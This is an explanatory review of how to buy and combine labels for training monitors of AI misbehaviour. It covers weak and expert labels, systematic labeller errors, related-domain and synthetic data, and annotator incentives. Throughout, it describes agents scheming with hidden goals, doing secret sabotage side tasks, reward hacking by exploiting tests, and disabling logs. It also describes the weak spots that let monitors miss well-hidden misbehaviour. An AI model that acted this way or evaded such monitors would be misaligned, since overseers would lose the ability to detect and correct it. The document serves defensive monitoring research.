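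## Cheap labels, expert labels and how to combine them

Crowd workers and language models can label cases for much less money than experts, but they make more mistakes. Researchers call their labels weak labels. If ten weak labels cost as much as one expert label, a developer who can afford 100 expert labels could instead buy 1,000 weak ones, or some of each.

### Weak labels first, then expert ones

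*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) compared many such splits on ordinary language tasks turned into yes-or-no questions. The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a small model trained on 8,000 correctly labelled examples. The strong model, Llama-3 8B, was 16 times as large. An expert label cost one unit of an imaginary currency and a weak label a tenth of a unit.

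The strong model first trained on weak labels until it stopped improving on held-back examples that also had weak labels. It then trained on different examples with correct labels, again until it stopped improving. When a split contained no labels of one type, the researchers skipped the stage that used them. The held-back examples counted towards the budget, but the 8,000 used to produce the weak labeller did not.

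On average over five tasks, the best split between weak and expert labels depended on the budget. Up to 64 units, buying only weak labels worked best, because 64 units buys either 64 expert labels, which are too few to train the model, or 640 weak labels, the last of which still helps. Between 256 and 512 units, a mixture worked best. By then the model had learned most of what it could from weak labels, but the budget was still too small to train it on expert labels alone. From 1,024 units, buying only expert labels worked best.

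The table gives the accuracy of the best split at each budget, averaged over three of the tasks.

| Budget in units | Weak share of labels, basic method | Basic method | With two examples in the prompt | With experts labelling uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% | 60% | 63% | 60% |
| 65 | 100% | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% | 77% | 79% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% | 87% |

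The weak shares are based on the number of labels rather than the money spent. At 257 units, nine in ten labels were weak, but they cost only about half of the budget. At 1,025 units, weak labels cost about 4% of the budget, so the result is close to that of buying only expert labels.

At the earlier price of $172 per verified agent transcript, 64 units cost about $11,000 and 1,024 units about $176,000. Many developers of agent monitors therefore won't be able to afford to rely on experts alone. If labels for one kind of misbehaviour don't help with another, the relevant budget is probably the one for each kind, which is smaller still. Weak labels can also cost much less than a tenth as much as stronger ones. In the TikTok study, a model's label cost about a seventy-fifth as much as a crowd worker's. Mallen and Belrose tried three prices for weak labels, and the overall pattern changed little.

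Larger models needed fewer expert labels. On MMLU, 256 or even 1,024 expert labels did not reliably draw out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but they drew out most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten, the fewest its training service accepted. OpenAI had already trained that model to answer questions, which may explain part of the result. Still, expert labels alone may be enough for a developer who fine-tunes a large, current model, even at a much lower budget.

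The last column of the table shows a variant in which experts labelled the cases with the most uncertain scores after the weak stage, meaning those nearest 0.5. At 257 units this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, which is within the variation between runs, and it didn't help at other budgets. It also makes the experts wait until the first round of training has finished.

These tasks involved little distribution shift, and the best accuracy was 88%, far below what a monitor needs when harmless transcripts vastly outnumber bad ones. Mallen and Belrose note that their benchmarks had too many doubtful labels to measure accuracy above 99%, so the study doesn't show how many expert labels it would take to reach that level.

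### The same trade under distribution shift

In the closest later test, *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) used three hate speech datasets that differ in source and in their definition of hate. They trained BERT, a small text classifier, on one dataset and adapted it to another, which gave six combinations. LLaMA-3 8B labelled the new dataset, and BERT trained on the labels that LLaMA was at least 85% sure of, together with human labels for randomly chosen posts. Where a post had both labels, the human one replaced LLaMA's. The table gives the average AUROC on the new dataset.

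| Human labels bought | Human labels only | Human labels plus LLaMA's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.672 | 0.861 |
| 200 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| 1,000 | 0.852 | 0.882 |
| 2,000 | 0.891 | 0.899 |

Much as in the earlier experiments, the weak labels helped a lot when human labels were scarce and almost not at all once there were 2,000. Adding the first 200 human labels to the weak labels improved the result by only 0.004. Weak labels from OLMo-1B, a much worse labeller that was wrong on 41% of its confident labels, improved the result by 0.032 at 200 human labels and slightly reduced it at 2,000.

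In these comparisons, the human labels came from the same dataset as the test cases. A developer who buys labels before launch can't count on that match. One dataset, HatEval, provides a closer test of the developer's situation, because posts with certain hashtags are hateful at different rates in its official test set than in its training data. On that test set, BERT had an AUROC of 0.657 or 0.683 after training on 2,000 human labels, depending on its starting point, while LLaMA's own predictions had an AUROC of 0.763. The human labels improved the classifier on cases like those the annotators had seen, but the improvement didn't carry over to the shifted test set. Before replacing a prompted monitor with a cheaper trained one, the developer should compare the two on shifted cases.

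Weak labels can also lose their value when the labeller itself is given unfamiliar cases. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained weak models in one setting, then used their labels on data from another setting to train a stronger model. With familiar photographs, weak labels closed about 61% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. With corrupted photographs, the strong model did worse than its weak labeller on 11 of the 19 corruption types.

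The results on text were less dramatic. On product reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, weak labels closed 11% of the gap for Llama and 30% for Qwen, compared with 31% and 53% on familiar ones. But these gaps were under five percentage points, and when a labeller trained to judge helpfulness had to judge harmlessness, the shift made hardly any difference.

Jeon and colleagues made weak labels more useful by combining labels from several weak models. They first trained the strong model on cases where all the weak models agreed, and it then learned how much weight to give each one. On the unfamiliar reviews, this closed 75% of the gap for Llama instead of 11%. The method needs at least one weak model that handles the new setting well, and it can't correct a mistake that all of them make.

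The number of correct labels a trained model needs to beat an untrained one still varies widely with recent models. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B needed 100 labels to overtake a ready-made decision model on two tasks, one of them hate speech, and between 500 and 2,500 on three others.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Tired annotators make random errors, which average out with more data. But an annotator who doesn't recognise a certain trick will consistently mislabel the cases that use it, and the monitor learns this systematic error.

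Suppose a labeller marks a share *a* of bad cases as harmless and a share *b* of harmless cases as bad. With unlimited weak labels, a monitor learns to predict the labeller's verdict, so its score approaches 1 − *a* for a clearly bad case and *b* for a clearly harmless one. If the labeller is wrong at random 20% of the time, every bad case scores 0.8 and every harmless one scores 0.2, so the monitor still ranks every bad case above every harmless one.

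Suppose, with invented figures, that another labeller misses 80% of the transcripts in which an agent weakens a test and flags 30% of harmless discussions about security. The weakened tests then score 0.2 and the harmless discussions 0.3, so the harmless transcripts wrongly rank as more suspicious, and more weak labels only make the monitor learn that order more precisely. If each of these kinds makes up 5% of the data and the labeller is wrong on 2% of the rest, its overall error rate is 7.3%, which looks much better than the random labeller's.

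*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) makes the same point for researchers who use model labels to measure an effect. Its simulations include one annotator who is 85% accurate with random errors and others who are about 94% accurate but miss more true cases in one group than in another. Even the more accurate annotators can bias the conclusion considerably.

By the earlier rule, *n* labels with random errors are worth about *n*(1 − 2*p*)² correct ones, so ten weak labels are worth more than one expert label if the error rate *p* is below about 34%. Systematic errors have no such threshold. Expert labels worked better at high budgets in Mallen and Belrose's experiments, which suggests that the small model's mistakes followed patterns that the large model learned, although very high error rates on some tasks could also explain the result.

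Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared the two types of error directly. They trained a small model on 2,818 examples to answer questions such as which department should handle a customer's message. In one run they replaced 20% of the labels with random wrong answers, and in another they replaced 20% with the answer that trained models most often confused with the right one.

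| Wrong labels | Accuracy | Correct examples that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 2,818 |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | about 1,100 (39%) |
| 20%, always the most confusable answer | 79.4% | about 455 (16%) |

The 39% is close to the 36% the rule predicts, though the rule is for two possible labels and these questions had up to twelve. Systematic errors more than doubled the loss. Each noisy result comes from one training run on synthetic messages without shift, so the percentages are rough.

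Not every experiment finds a difference between real annotators' mistakes and random errors. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of unsupported statements on labels with 15% errors. Real annotators' mistakes lowered its F1 from 0.663 to between 0.632 and 0.638, and random errors lowered it to 0.631. Their introduction says that errors tied to particular cases do significant damage, but in these results such errors did about as much damage as random ones. The detector was poor even with clean labels, which left less room for a difference to appear.

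Language models tend to make systematic errors when they label data. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) found that these errors depend on how the classes are related, rather than being random. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025), both the labelling model and the classifier trained on its labels did badly on rare classes, and adding more model labels stopped improving the classifier sooner than adding correct labels did. Misbehaviour is usually a rare class, so monitors trained on model labels may also do badly on it.

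It is hard to guess whether a model will label too much or too little text as abusive. According to the review *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), some older instruction-trained models consistently label too little. LLaMA-3 did the opposite on HateXplain, one of the datasets Shubeli and colleagues used. There, 35% of its confident labels were wrong, and in 99% of those errors it called a harmless post hateful.

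Expert labels help most where errors are concentrated like this. On HateXplain, an expert who checked only the posts that LLaMA had confidently called hateful would find nearly all of its confident mistakes. Checking the posts it had confidently called harmless would mostly confirm correct labels.

### How well language models match experts

Most of the evidence on specialised domains is from medicine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement with experts of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks, such as extracting facts from records, and 0.64 to 0.79 on summaries and reports. On complex reasoning, models agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another. A developer can't expect closer agreement than that, and paying for a single physician's opinion won't settle such cases either. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*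 (2026), which covers 134 studies, finds moderate to strong agreement in many settings, but agreement varies widely by task, scoring instructions and model.

Most of these tasks have fairly definite answers. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a study in which open models agreed with human annotators on 68% to 99% of safety judgments about medical answers. A monitor for subtly harmful advice has to make harder judgments, such as whether an open-ended answer leaves out something important. The paper treats a model's ability to do this as unresolved.

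Long material is difficult for both models and people. Chen and colleagues asked a leading commercial model whether answers were faithful to documents, some of them tens of thousands of characters long, and it was right 74.9% of the time. Trained annotators working alone judged single sentences correctly about 77% of the time, and when two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Replacing the model with one non-expert would therefore improve accuracy only slightly, while getting a second opinion would improve it much more. A prompted judge's F1 also fell from 0.71 on documents under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those over 5,000, and many agent transcripts are much longer.

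A labeller's accuracy on one dataset is a poor predictor of its accuracy on another, even for the same task. LLaMA's confident labels were wrong 7%, 24% and 35% of the time on the three hate-speech datasets. These rates differ partly because the datasets define hate differently. If a cheap labeller is applying the wrong definition, the developer should rewrite its instructions before paying experts to correct its labels.

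There is little published evidence of this kind on sabotage or deception by agents. The medical figures are a reason to try cheap labels on well-defined questions, such as whether an agent deleted a file without permission, but they are weak evidence about whether a model can recognise a hidden motive.

### Full labels or quick comparisons

When two models have scored the same post for risk, an expert moderator can often tell at a glance which score is closer to the truth, which is quicker than assessing the post in full. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, worked out how to divide a budget between such comparisons and full labels.

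A comparison costs 1 and a full label costs *ρ*, which is greater than 1. The purchases have to satisfy

*ρ* × (number of full labels) + (number of comparisons) ≤ *B*

If *ρ* is 5 and *B* is 1,000, the developer can afford 200 full labels, 1,000 comparisons, or 100 full labels and 500 comparisons. The method assigns each case probabilities of getting a full label, a comparison or neither, based on its content and the two models' scores. It uses a small set of fully labelled cases to estimate which probabilities give the most precise final result within the budget.

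Dong and colleagues prove that some full labels are always necessary. If two models give a sabotaged transcript low risk scores, say 0.1 and 0.2, a comparison shows only that 0.2 is closer, and no number of comparisons would reveal that both scores are far too low. Comparisons are worth buying as well if they add enough information for their price.

The method estimates a statistic, such as how politeness relates to hedging words in online requests, rather than training a classifier, so its formula for dividing the budget may not carry over to monitors. Monitors probably still need some full labels, because comparisons leave out information that full labels provide.

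### Annotators who lean on the model

Developers often show annotators a model's suggested label to save time. If the suggestions are nearly always right, an annotator can accept them all without checking and still look accurate. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses the cost of preventing this.

In their model, the suggestion is wrong with probability *p*, and the annotator chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, *e* is also the chance of catching a wrong suggestion, and the effort costs the annotator *e*²/2. If each correct label earns a payment *R*, the annotator's expected gain is

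*R* × (1 − *p*(1 − *e*)) − *e*²/2

This is largest at *e* = *Rp*. To get an effort of 0.8, the developer has to pay 8 per correct label when the suggestions are wrong 10% of the time, and 80 when they are wrong 1% of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment formula based only on measured accuracy, the cost of keeping annotators careful grows without limit as the model improves.

Their solution is to plant check items, which are cases with a deliberately wrong suggestion and a known correct answer. Check items make up a share *s* of the tasks, and the developer pays a bonus *b* for each one the annotator gets right. The best effort is then *e* = *sb*, which doesn't depend on how accurate the model is. With 5% check items and a bonus of 16, the effort is again 0.8. The expected bonus per task is 0.05 × 16 × 0.8, or 0.64, compared with payments of 8 or 80.

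A developer can make check items by changing correct suggestions into wrong ones, or by reusing real mistakes that people corrected earlier. Altered suggestions are easy to produce in quantity, but annotators may spot them if they don't resemble the model's usual mistakes. Real mistakes are harder to recognise as tests, but the developer needs a stock of them. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing the two.

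They estimate saving about 70% to 80% of the budget on a survey and a protein dataset. However, their annotators were simulated and followed the same effort formula, and real annotators may not calculate so carefully. The tasks were also limited to estimating statistics.

Evidence from real people shows a weaker effect. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected tables of emissions data that a model had filled in. They tended only slightly to report too few errors, and the accuracy of the first few tables didn't change how they treated later ones. People who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate overall, although they also changed more entries that were already correct. A developer can measure the effect with a control group of annotators who see no suggestions, as *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) did.

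### From a double-labelled sample to a routing rule

Before buying most of the labels, the developer should have experts and the cheap labeller judge the same small sample from each domain. The experts shouldn't see the cheap labels. Bad cases are rare, so a random sample would contain few of them. The developer could instead start with 50 cases that the cheap labeller flagged and 50 that it passed.

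The developer then needs to weight the results by how common each group is. In an invented example, the cheap labeller flags 5% of transcripts, and experts find 30 bad transcripts among 50 flagged ones and one among 50 passed ones. Flagged bad transcripts are then 60% of 5%, or 3% of all transcripts, and passed bad transcripts are 2% of 95%, or 1.9%. The cheap labeller agrees with the experts 96% of the time but misses 39% of the bad transcripts. The 39% figure depends on the single bad transcript found in the passed group, so the developer should have experts check more of that group before relying on it.

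Next, the developer reads the errors and sorts them by domain, direction and kind. To find out whether the errors are random, the developer can collect verdicts from two more labellers, preferably different models. If each of the three is wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only about 10% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but still 20% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. The table uses invented results to show what the developer might buy in response.

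| Domain | Bad cases missed | Harmless cases flagged | What the errors have in common | What to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud chats | 6% | 5% | Nothing obvious | Cheap labels only |
| Medical chats | 20% | 18% | Little; the labellers err on different cases | Three cheap labels per case |
| Security questions | 5% | 35% | Harmless talk about known exploits | Expert checks of flagged cases |
| Coding agents | 60% | 4% | Nearly all involve edited tests | Expert labels wherever an agent edits tests |

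For the coding agents, checking only the flagged transcripts would miss most of the errors, because the labeller had not flagged the bad ones. *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, uses a similar rule, accepting model labels for the classes where they match human judgment well enough and leaving the others to people.

Within a domain, experts can start with the cases where the cheap labeller is least certain. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) does this until the whole dataset meets a chosen standard of accuracy. But this can miss systematic errors. LLaMA, for example, labelled harmless posts as hateful with high confidence. Experts can also check cases where the labeller disagrees with the classifier being trained. LLaMA had mislabelled 40% of the posts that Shubeli and colleagues chose this way, compared with 26% of randomly chosen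 posts.

Expert labels may need rechecking too. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025), researchers checked 45 film-review sentences whose labels had extremely low probability under a large model, and 75% of those labels were wrong. Rechecking the few least probable labels therefore takes little work for the number of mistakes it finds.

The developer can then train one monitor on the pilot's cheap labels, one on its expert labels, and one on both. If the combined monitor does best on separate expert-labelled cases, the developer should keep buying both types. If it does no better than the one trained on expert labels alone, the cheap labels have stopped helping. The test cases must have expert labels because a monitor tends to score well against labels that share its mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that one prompted judge had an F1 of 0.69 against human labels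 but 0.93 against labels from another model judge.

The routing rule applies only to the domains in the sample. A biology case study, *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026), found that the relationship between the data and its weak labels can change from one setting to another. Each new domain therefore needs its own double-labelled sample, and so does each new version of the cheap labeller. For agent transcripts, the 100 expert labels add about $17,200 per domain.

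## Standing in for scarce cases with related and synthetic data

Neither experts nor cheap labellers can help when there are no cases to label. Even Anthropic's search of its transcripts found only four serious incidents, and a developer about to launch a new kind of agent has none. Such a developer can use labels from a related domain where bad cases are common, or synthetic cases written by a language model.

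### Labels from a related domain

Martin and Roger tested how well training on related labels works for agent monitoring. In their agent transcripts, a model either did only what the user asked or also carried out a harmful side task. They trained Qwen3 models on one dataset at a time, then tested them on transcripts from two environments that none of the training data covered. For comparison, they trained the same models on agent transcripts from two other environments.

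Training on conversations in which users sought help with cyber harm recovered 75% of the gain from direct training. Film reviews labelled by sentiment and conversations about chemical harm, which are less like agent work, helped less. The cyber-harm dataset was more than ten times as large as the direct one, so the 75% doesn't measure the value of a related label relative to a direct label.

In another experiment, the researchers asked the models to summarise transcripts that contained a harmful side task. Direct training made the models more likely to mention the side task and to call it suspicious. Training on cyber harm didn't make them mention it more often, but when they did, they were more likely to call it suspicious. Related labels may therefore teach a monitor what counts as harm without teaching it where to look in an agent's work. If so, a monitor trained only on related labels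 will do worst on well-hidden actions.

Related labels also helped when the developer had some direct ones. Martin and Roger kept the agent transcripts fixed and added increasing numbers of cyber-harm conversations, each with its own question for the monitor. Performance was still improving with 14 conversations for every agent transcript. The confidence intervals for the AUROC on agent transcripts were about 0.04 wide, so the overall trend is more reliable than the change between any two consecutive amounts of added data.

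An unrelated dataset makes a useful control. In one test, the monitor had to spot a model secretly working on a maths problem while answering a biology question. Training on film reviews helped a surprising amount, partly because the untrained monitor's scores were badly calibrated on that data. If film reviews help as much as the related labels, the monitor has probably learned little about misbehaviour from either.

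### When related labels start to hurt

Adding too much related data can hurt performance. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) reports that, in several image-recognition tasks, adding related examples reduced errors on the target task up to a threshold and increased them beyond it.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a developer wants to know the average score that a probe gives to bad cases in the target domain. The developer has *n* cases from that domain and *m* from a related one, where the true average differs by *δ*. If individual scores have variance *σ*² in both domains, the expected squared error of the combined average is

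*σ*²/(*n* + *m*) + (*mδ*/(*n* + *m*))²

The first term is random error, which shrinks as the developer adds cases. The second is the error from mixing in a different but related domain, and it grows with that domain's share. The table gives the total error for 10 target cases and a variance of 1.

| Related cases added | Similar domain (*δ* = 0.1) | Less similar domain (*δ* = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
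| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.081 |
| 30 | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| 140 | 0.015 | 0.113 |

Adding 140 cases from the similar domain removes most of the error. Adding 10 cases from the less similar domain helps, but adding 140 leaves the developer worse off than adding none.

A monitor can often distinguish cases from the two domains, so it doesn't have to average the domains like this. Martin and Roger made the distinction easier by asking a different question for each dataset, which may be why a ratio of 14 to 1 still helped. A developer can look for the threshold by training monitors with no related data, a moderate amount and all of it, then comparing them on target cases.

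### Rules that spread too widely or refuse to change

Martin and Roger also found two ways in which training on a single related task makes a monitor worse. In overflowing, as they call it, the monitor applies its rule too widely. After training with a question specifically about cyber harm, it also flagged requests about chemical harm and misinformation. In sticking, the monitor keeps answering the old question when asked a new one. When the researchers showed the trained monitor the same type of conversation but asked whether the user was French, it still answered yes for the harmful ones, although it had answered correctly before training.

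In both cases the monitor had inferred its task from the training data instead of from the question. Transfer may require some overflowing, since a monitor that had learned a rule only about cyberattacks would have had little to apply to agents. Overflowing does little damage if one review team handles every type of harm, but it causes false alarms if each alarm blocks a reply. Sticking is a problem for a developer who plans to respond to new incidents by rewriting the monitor's prompt, because the new prompt may have no effect on transcripts that resemble the training data.

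Training on instruction-following data (ordinary requests paired with helpful replies) largely corrected both failures and only slightly reduced performance on the original task. Shuffling this data together with the classification data didn't work well. A classification example has one token to learn from, while the replies averaged about 4,000. If a shuffled batch of 64 examples included one classification example, it would supply only one of about 252,000 tokens to learn from.

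Martin and Roger therefore did all the classification training first. Monitors trained on 3,000 agent transcripts and then 200,000 instruction examples did about as well as those given only the classification training, at all three model sizes. Giving the classification examples more weight in the loss also prevented the dilution. Neither fix needs annotators, because the model being trained wrote the replies itself.

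### Synthetic cases with a known label

The cyber-harm conversations were synthetic. A model generated 10 user personas and 200 scenarios, half of them harmful, and wrote conversations for each combination. The personas were ambiguous so that the user's identity wouldn't reveal the label. A stronger model then graded the 53,333 conversations, and 46,623 passed.

Developers choose a synthetic example's label in advance by instructing the generator to write a harmful or a harmless case, so nobody has to label the example afterwards. The label is wrong only if the output doesn't match the instruction, which is why the grading step matters.

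Agent transcripts are harder to write because they also contain the output of every tool. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, built two pipelines to produce transcripts for detecting scheming, in which an agent pursues a goal of its own and hides this from people. In the first, STRIDE, one model writes the whole transcript at once. A second model estimates how likely the transcript is to have come from a real computer environment, and the first model revises it. In the second, Gloom, one model plays an agent with a hidden goal while another plays the computer and invents the tool outputs.

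Each pipeline produced 1,000 transcripts, half of which contained scheming. The researchers used these to choose and improve prompts for monitors, which received the agent's actions but not its reasoning. They then tested the monitors on 7,500 transcripts from five environments in which agents ran real code. Some of the agents had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task, and a program checked whether they had succeeded.

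Storf and colleagues tried 15 prompts on three commercial models and picked the combination that did best on synthetic data. They measured average recall over false-positive rates from 0 to 20%, where a perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.1. On the realistic transcripts, the combination picked using STRIDE data scored 0.866, and the one picked using Gloom data scored 0.853. So synthetic cases were enough to choose a good monitor without any realistic examples.

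The researchers further revised the best prompts by hand and with two automated methods, but only the manual revision on STRIDE gave a significant improvement. Correcting one type of mistake often caused others, and some of the revised prompts exploited quirks of the synthetic transcripts. A larger synthetic set probably wouldn't have changed much, because the ranking of the prompts had settled by about 1,000 cases.

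Unrealistic training data doesn't seem to have been the main limit on the monitors' performance. When Storf and colleagues tuned a monitor on 1,000 transcripts from the test environments, it scored 0.81, no better than the monitors tuned on synthetic data. But this tuning was brief and used only some of the environments. Choosing among 15 prompts also requires little information, so real cases might help more with a method that changes the monitor's weights.

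### Fine-tuning on synthetic transcripts

Two experiments tested such methods and reached different conclusions. Storf and colleagues ran a small test on Kimi K2.6, an open model. Choosing the best of 15 prompts raised its score by 0.19, but fine-tuning on all 2,000 synthetic transcripts gave no significant improvement over the best prompt.

Other researchers reported better results in May 2026 with monitors they call deliberative. They combined STRIDE and Gloom transcripts with public datasets of sabotage and other agent misbehaviour, for up to 8,688 transcripts. They trained the monitors on written explanations instead of bare labels. For each transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the relevant actions, gave the most plausible innocent and guilty interpretations, and then chose a score. A different model discarded weak explanations.

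On six datasets from outside the training set, a 27-billion-parameter monitor trained this way beat several small commercial models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written its explanations. Larger commercial models did better but cost much more to run. Increasing the training set from 204 transcripts to 8,688 generally improved results, though most of the gain came early.

Variety seems to have mattered as well. The researchers started with STRIDE alone and added the other sources in stages. Not every addition helped, but the largest gains came from the sources least like STRIDE, such as covert sabotage in code and misbehaviour at the command line. Each stage also added transcripts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

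The deliberative monitors had over four times as much data as the Kimi test, from more sources and with explanations. Any of these differences could explain their better results. A better prompt might also have produced part of their gain. A developer should therefore try a dozen or so prompts first, which needs only a modest labelled set, and compare any fine-tuned monitor with the best of them.

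### Why the filter needs to know the answer

Generators don't always follow instructions, so someone has to remove the examples that don't fit the request. Using a model for this is circular, because a filter that looks for misbehaviour is itself a monitor. If it misses the same kinds of misbehaviour as the monitor being trained, it will discard the examples that would help that monitor most.

Suppose a generator is prompted to write 100 transcripts of misbehaviour. In 60 the misbehaviour is obvious, in 30 it is well hidden, and 10 contain none. A filter that has to find the misbehaviour by itself keeps the 60 obvious cases and rejects the other 40. A monitor that catches only obvious misbehaviour would then score 100% recall on the filtered data, but its recall on all 90 transcripts that contain misbehaviour would be 67% (60 out of 90).

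Storf and colleagues avoided this by giving the filter the generator's instructions. The filter then only had to confirm that the transcript followed them, which is much easier than inferring them from the transcript. They removed the instructions before passing the transcript to the monitor. In the invented example, a filter with the instructions would keep all 90 genuine cases and reject only the 10 failures.

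The safety organisation Apollo Research recommends the same approach. Its *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) adds that the labelling system can use far more computing power than would be practical for a deployed monitor, for instance by combining many models or running tools to check claims.

A filter can also be too strict about what counts as misbehaviour. For their test set, Storf and colleagues kept a transcript as scheming only if the agent's side task succeeded, which excluded about 49% of the transcripts with a side task. Their test shows little about failed attempts. For a monitor of cheating in code, *HackTrace* (2026) concludes that labels should reflect what the model attempted rather than whether it succeeded. A developer who also wants to catch failed attempts should keep them and label them as misbehaviour. Labelling them harmless would be worse than leaving them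 out, because the monitor would learn to ignore the early signs of an attack.

### How much a few real cases add

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, measured what real cases add to a synthetic training set. They trained probes to recognise conversations that could have serious consequences, using examples written by GPT-4o. In its first attempts, a few words gave away the label, so the researchers had it invent situations before writing each one up in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also dropped ambiguous examples and those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort too easily.

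The resulting probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on six outside datasets, most of them written by people. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

Adding just 32 examples, half of them high-stakes, from the datasets used for testing clearly improved the probes. With more of these examples, the probes outperformed the best prompted model. Training on synthetic data first and real data afterwards worked slightly better than mixing the two. Even with 256 real examples, probes trained on both real and synthetic data did better than probes trained on real data alone.

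At the earlier price of $172 per agent transcript, 32 labels would cost about $5,500, so finding 16 real bad cases is harder than paying for the labels. 32 examples may also help less with other concepts. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probes may partly have learned its view of what is high-stakes. Checkervarty also found that different kinds of high-stakes conversation substitute for one another unusually well. If a concept is made up of unrelated faults, 16 bad cases might not include every kind.

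Real cases sometimes add almost nothing. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, prepared a monitor for reward hacking before the model had begun to do it. Reward hacking here meant passing a programming test by exploiting flaws in the test instead of solving the problem. Another model wrote three types of example: one used an exploit, one considered an exploit but solved the problem honestly, and one never considered an exploit. Without the second type, a monitor could learn to flag any mention of an exploit.

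The researchers ran these texts through a coding model that almost never cheated and trained a monitor on its activations. Further training produced a version that cheated often. On 553 responses from the new version, the unchanged monitor flagged every response that cheated and raised 14 false alarms. Ten of the 14 wrongly flagged responses contained reasoning about an exploit.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also trained monitors on real responses from the new version. Those monitors also caught every cheating response, with about as many false alarms. But the study covered a single small update to one model, and the researchers hadn't fixed the alarm rule in advance. They also knew all three exploits beforehand, so the generator could describe exactly the cheating the monitor had to detect. Synthetic data is likely to work less well for misbehaviour nobody has thought of yet.

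### Whether generated misbehaviour is the real thing

Apollo Research's agenda optimistically describes monitoring data as "near-unlimited". Apollo aims to turn $10 million to $100 million into extremely good monitors for coding agents. Where possible, it would get labels from tasks in which a program can check for the misbehaviour. Apollo says that existing environments of this type can't yet supply enough transcripts by themselves, so it currently inserts failures into real coding-agent transcripts, using a library of more than 40 descriptions drawn from past incidents and theoretical concerns.

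A generator working from descriptions of 40 problems can write a million transcripts and still cover only those 40 problems. Beyond some point, the developer would do better to write more descriptions than to generate more transcripts.

A deeper objection is that a model following instructions to misbehave may differ from one that misbehaves of its own accord. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) examines prompts that give a model a role and a reason to lie. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered one such prompt as if writing a short story, describing its character's posture and voice. When the researchers asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it drop the character.

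A probe trained on such answers may learn to recognise role-play rather than deception. The label can be wrong even when the generator followed its instructions. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They argue that the prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its false answer wasn't a lie.

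Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently check whether detectors trained on simple or staged deception will also catch strategic deception, because researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic. Looking for examples in ordinary use doesn't solve this, since there are usually several possible explanations for what a model did.

The objection is strongest when the label depends on a motive. A program can often check whether an agent turned off a log without permission, without knowing why the agent did it. It is much harder to establish whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. Developers should therefore define synthetic labels by actions where possible, and treat a monitor of motives as unproven however well it does on synthetic tests.

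Even when labels are based on actions, real cases may look different from synthetic ones. When Storf and colleagues read the reasoning of their successful monitors, they found that some detections relied on comments in which the agent mentioned keeping its changes subtle. An agent that misbehaves without being instructed to may not leave such comments.

Inserting misbehaviour into real transcripts at least keeps the surrounding context realistic. Li and colleagues did this for HackBench because natural cheating was too rare and covered too few types. A model added cheating commands to transcripts of real research agents and updated the later outputs to match. Two other models audited the results, and people settled cases where the auditors disagreed. The benchmark has 128 transcripts with inserted cheating and 41 with natural cheating.

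Inserted commands may still differ in style from the text around them. If only the bad transcripts contain insertions, a monitor can learn to detect the editing instead of the misbehaviour. The developer can prevent this by having the same model insert harmless commands into other transcripts. It also helps to include the monitored models' unscripted behaviour. In FIBS, Hollinsworth and colleagues drew 18% of the transcripts from models' own behaviour.

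### When real labels are worth more

Evidence from other tasks suggests that the first few real examples are the most valuable. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) trained models to check facts and answer questions, keeping the number of training examples fixed. In training sets of 5,000, replacing only 125 synthetic examples with human-written ones reliably improved the results.

Synthetic data can be the better choice once price is taken into account. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared human and synthetic data at equal cost for training language models on preferences between answers. Synthetic data was better at low budgets. As spending rose, human data caught up on helpfulness but not on summarisation. The human labels cost only $1.00 to $1.60 each, so synthetic data might keep its advantage at higher budgets for more expensive agent transcripts.

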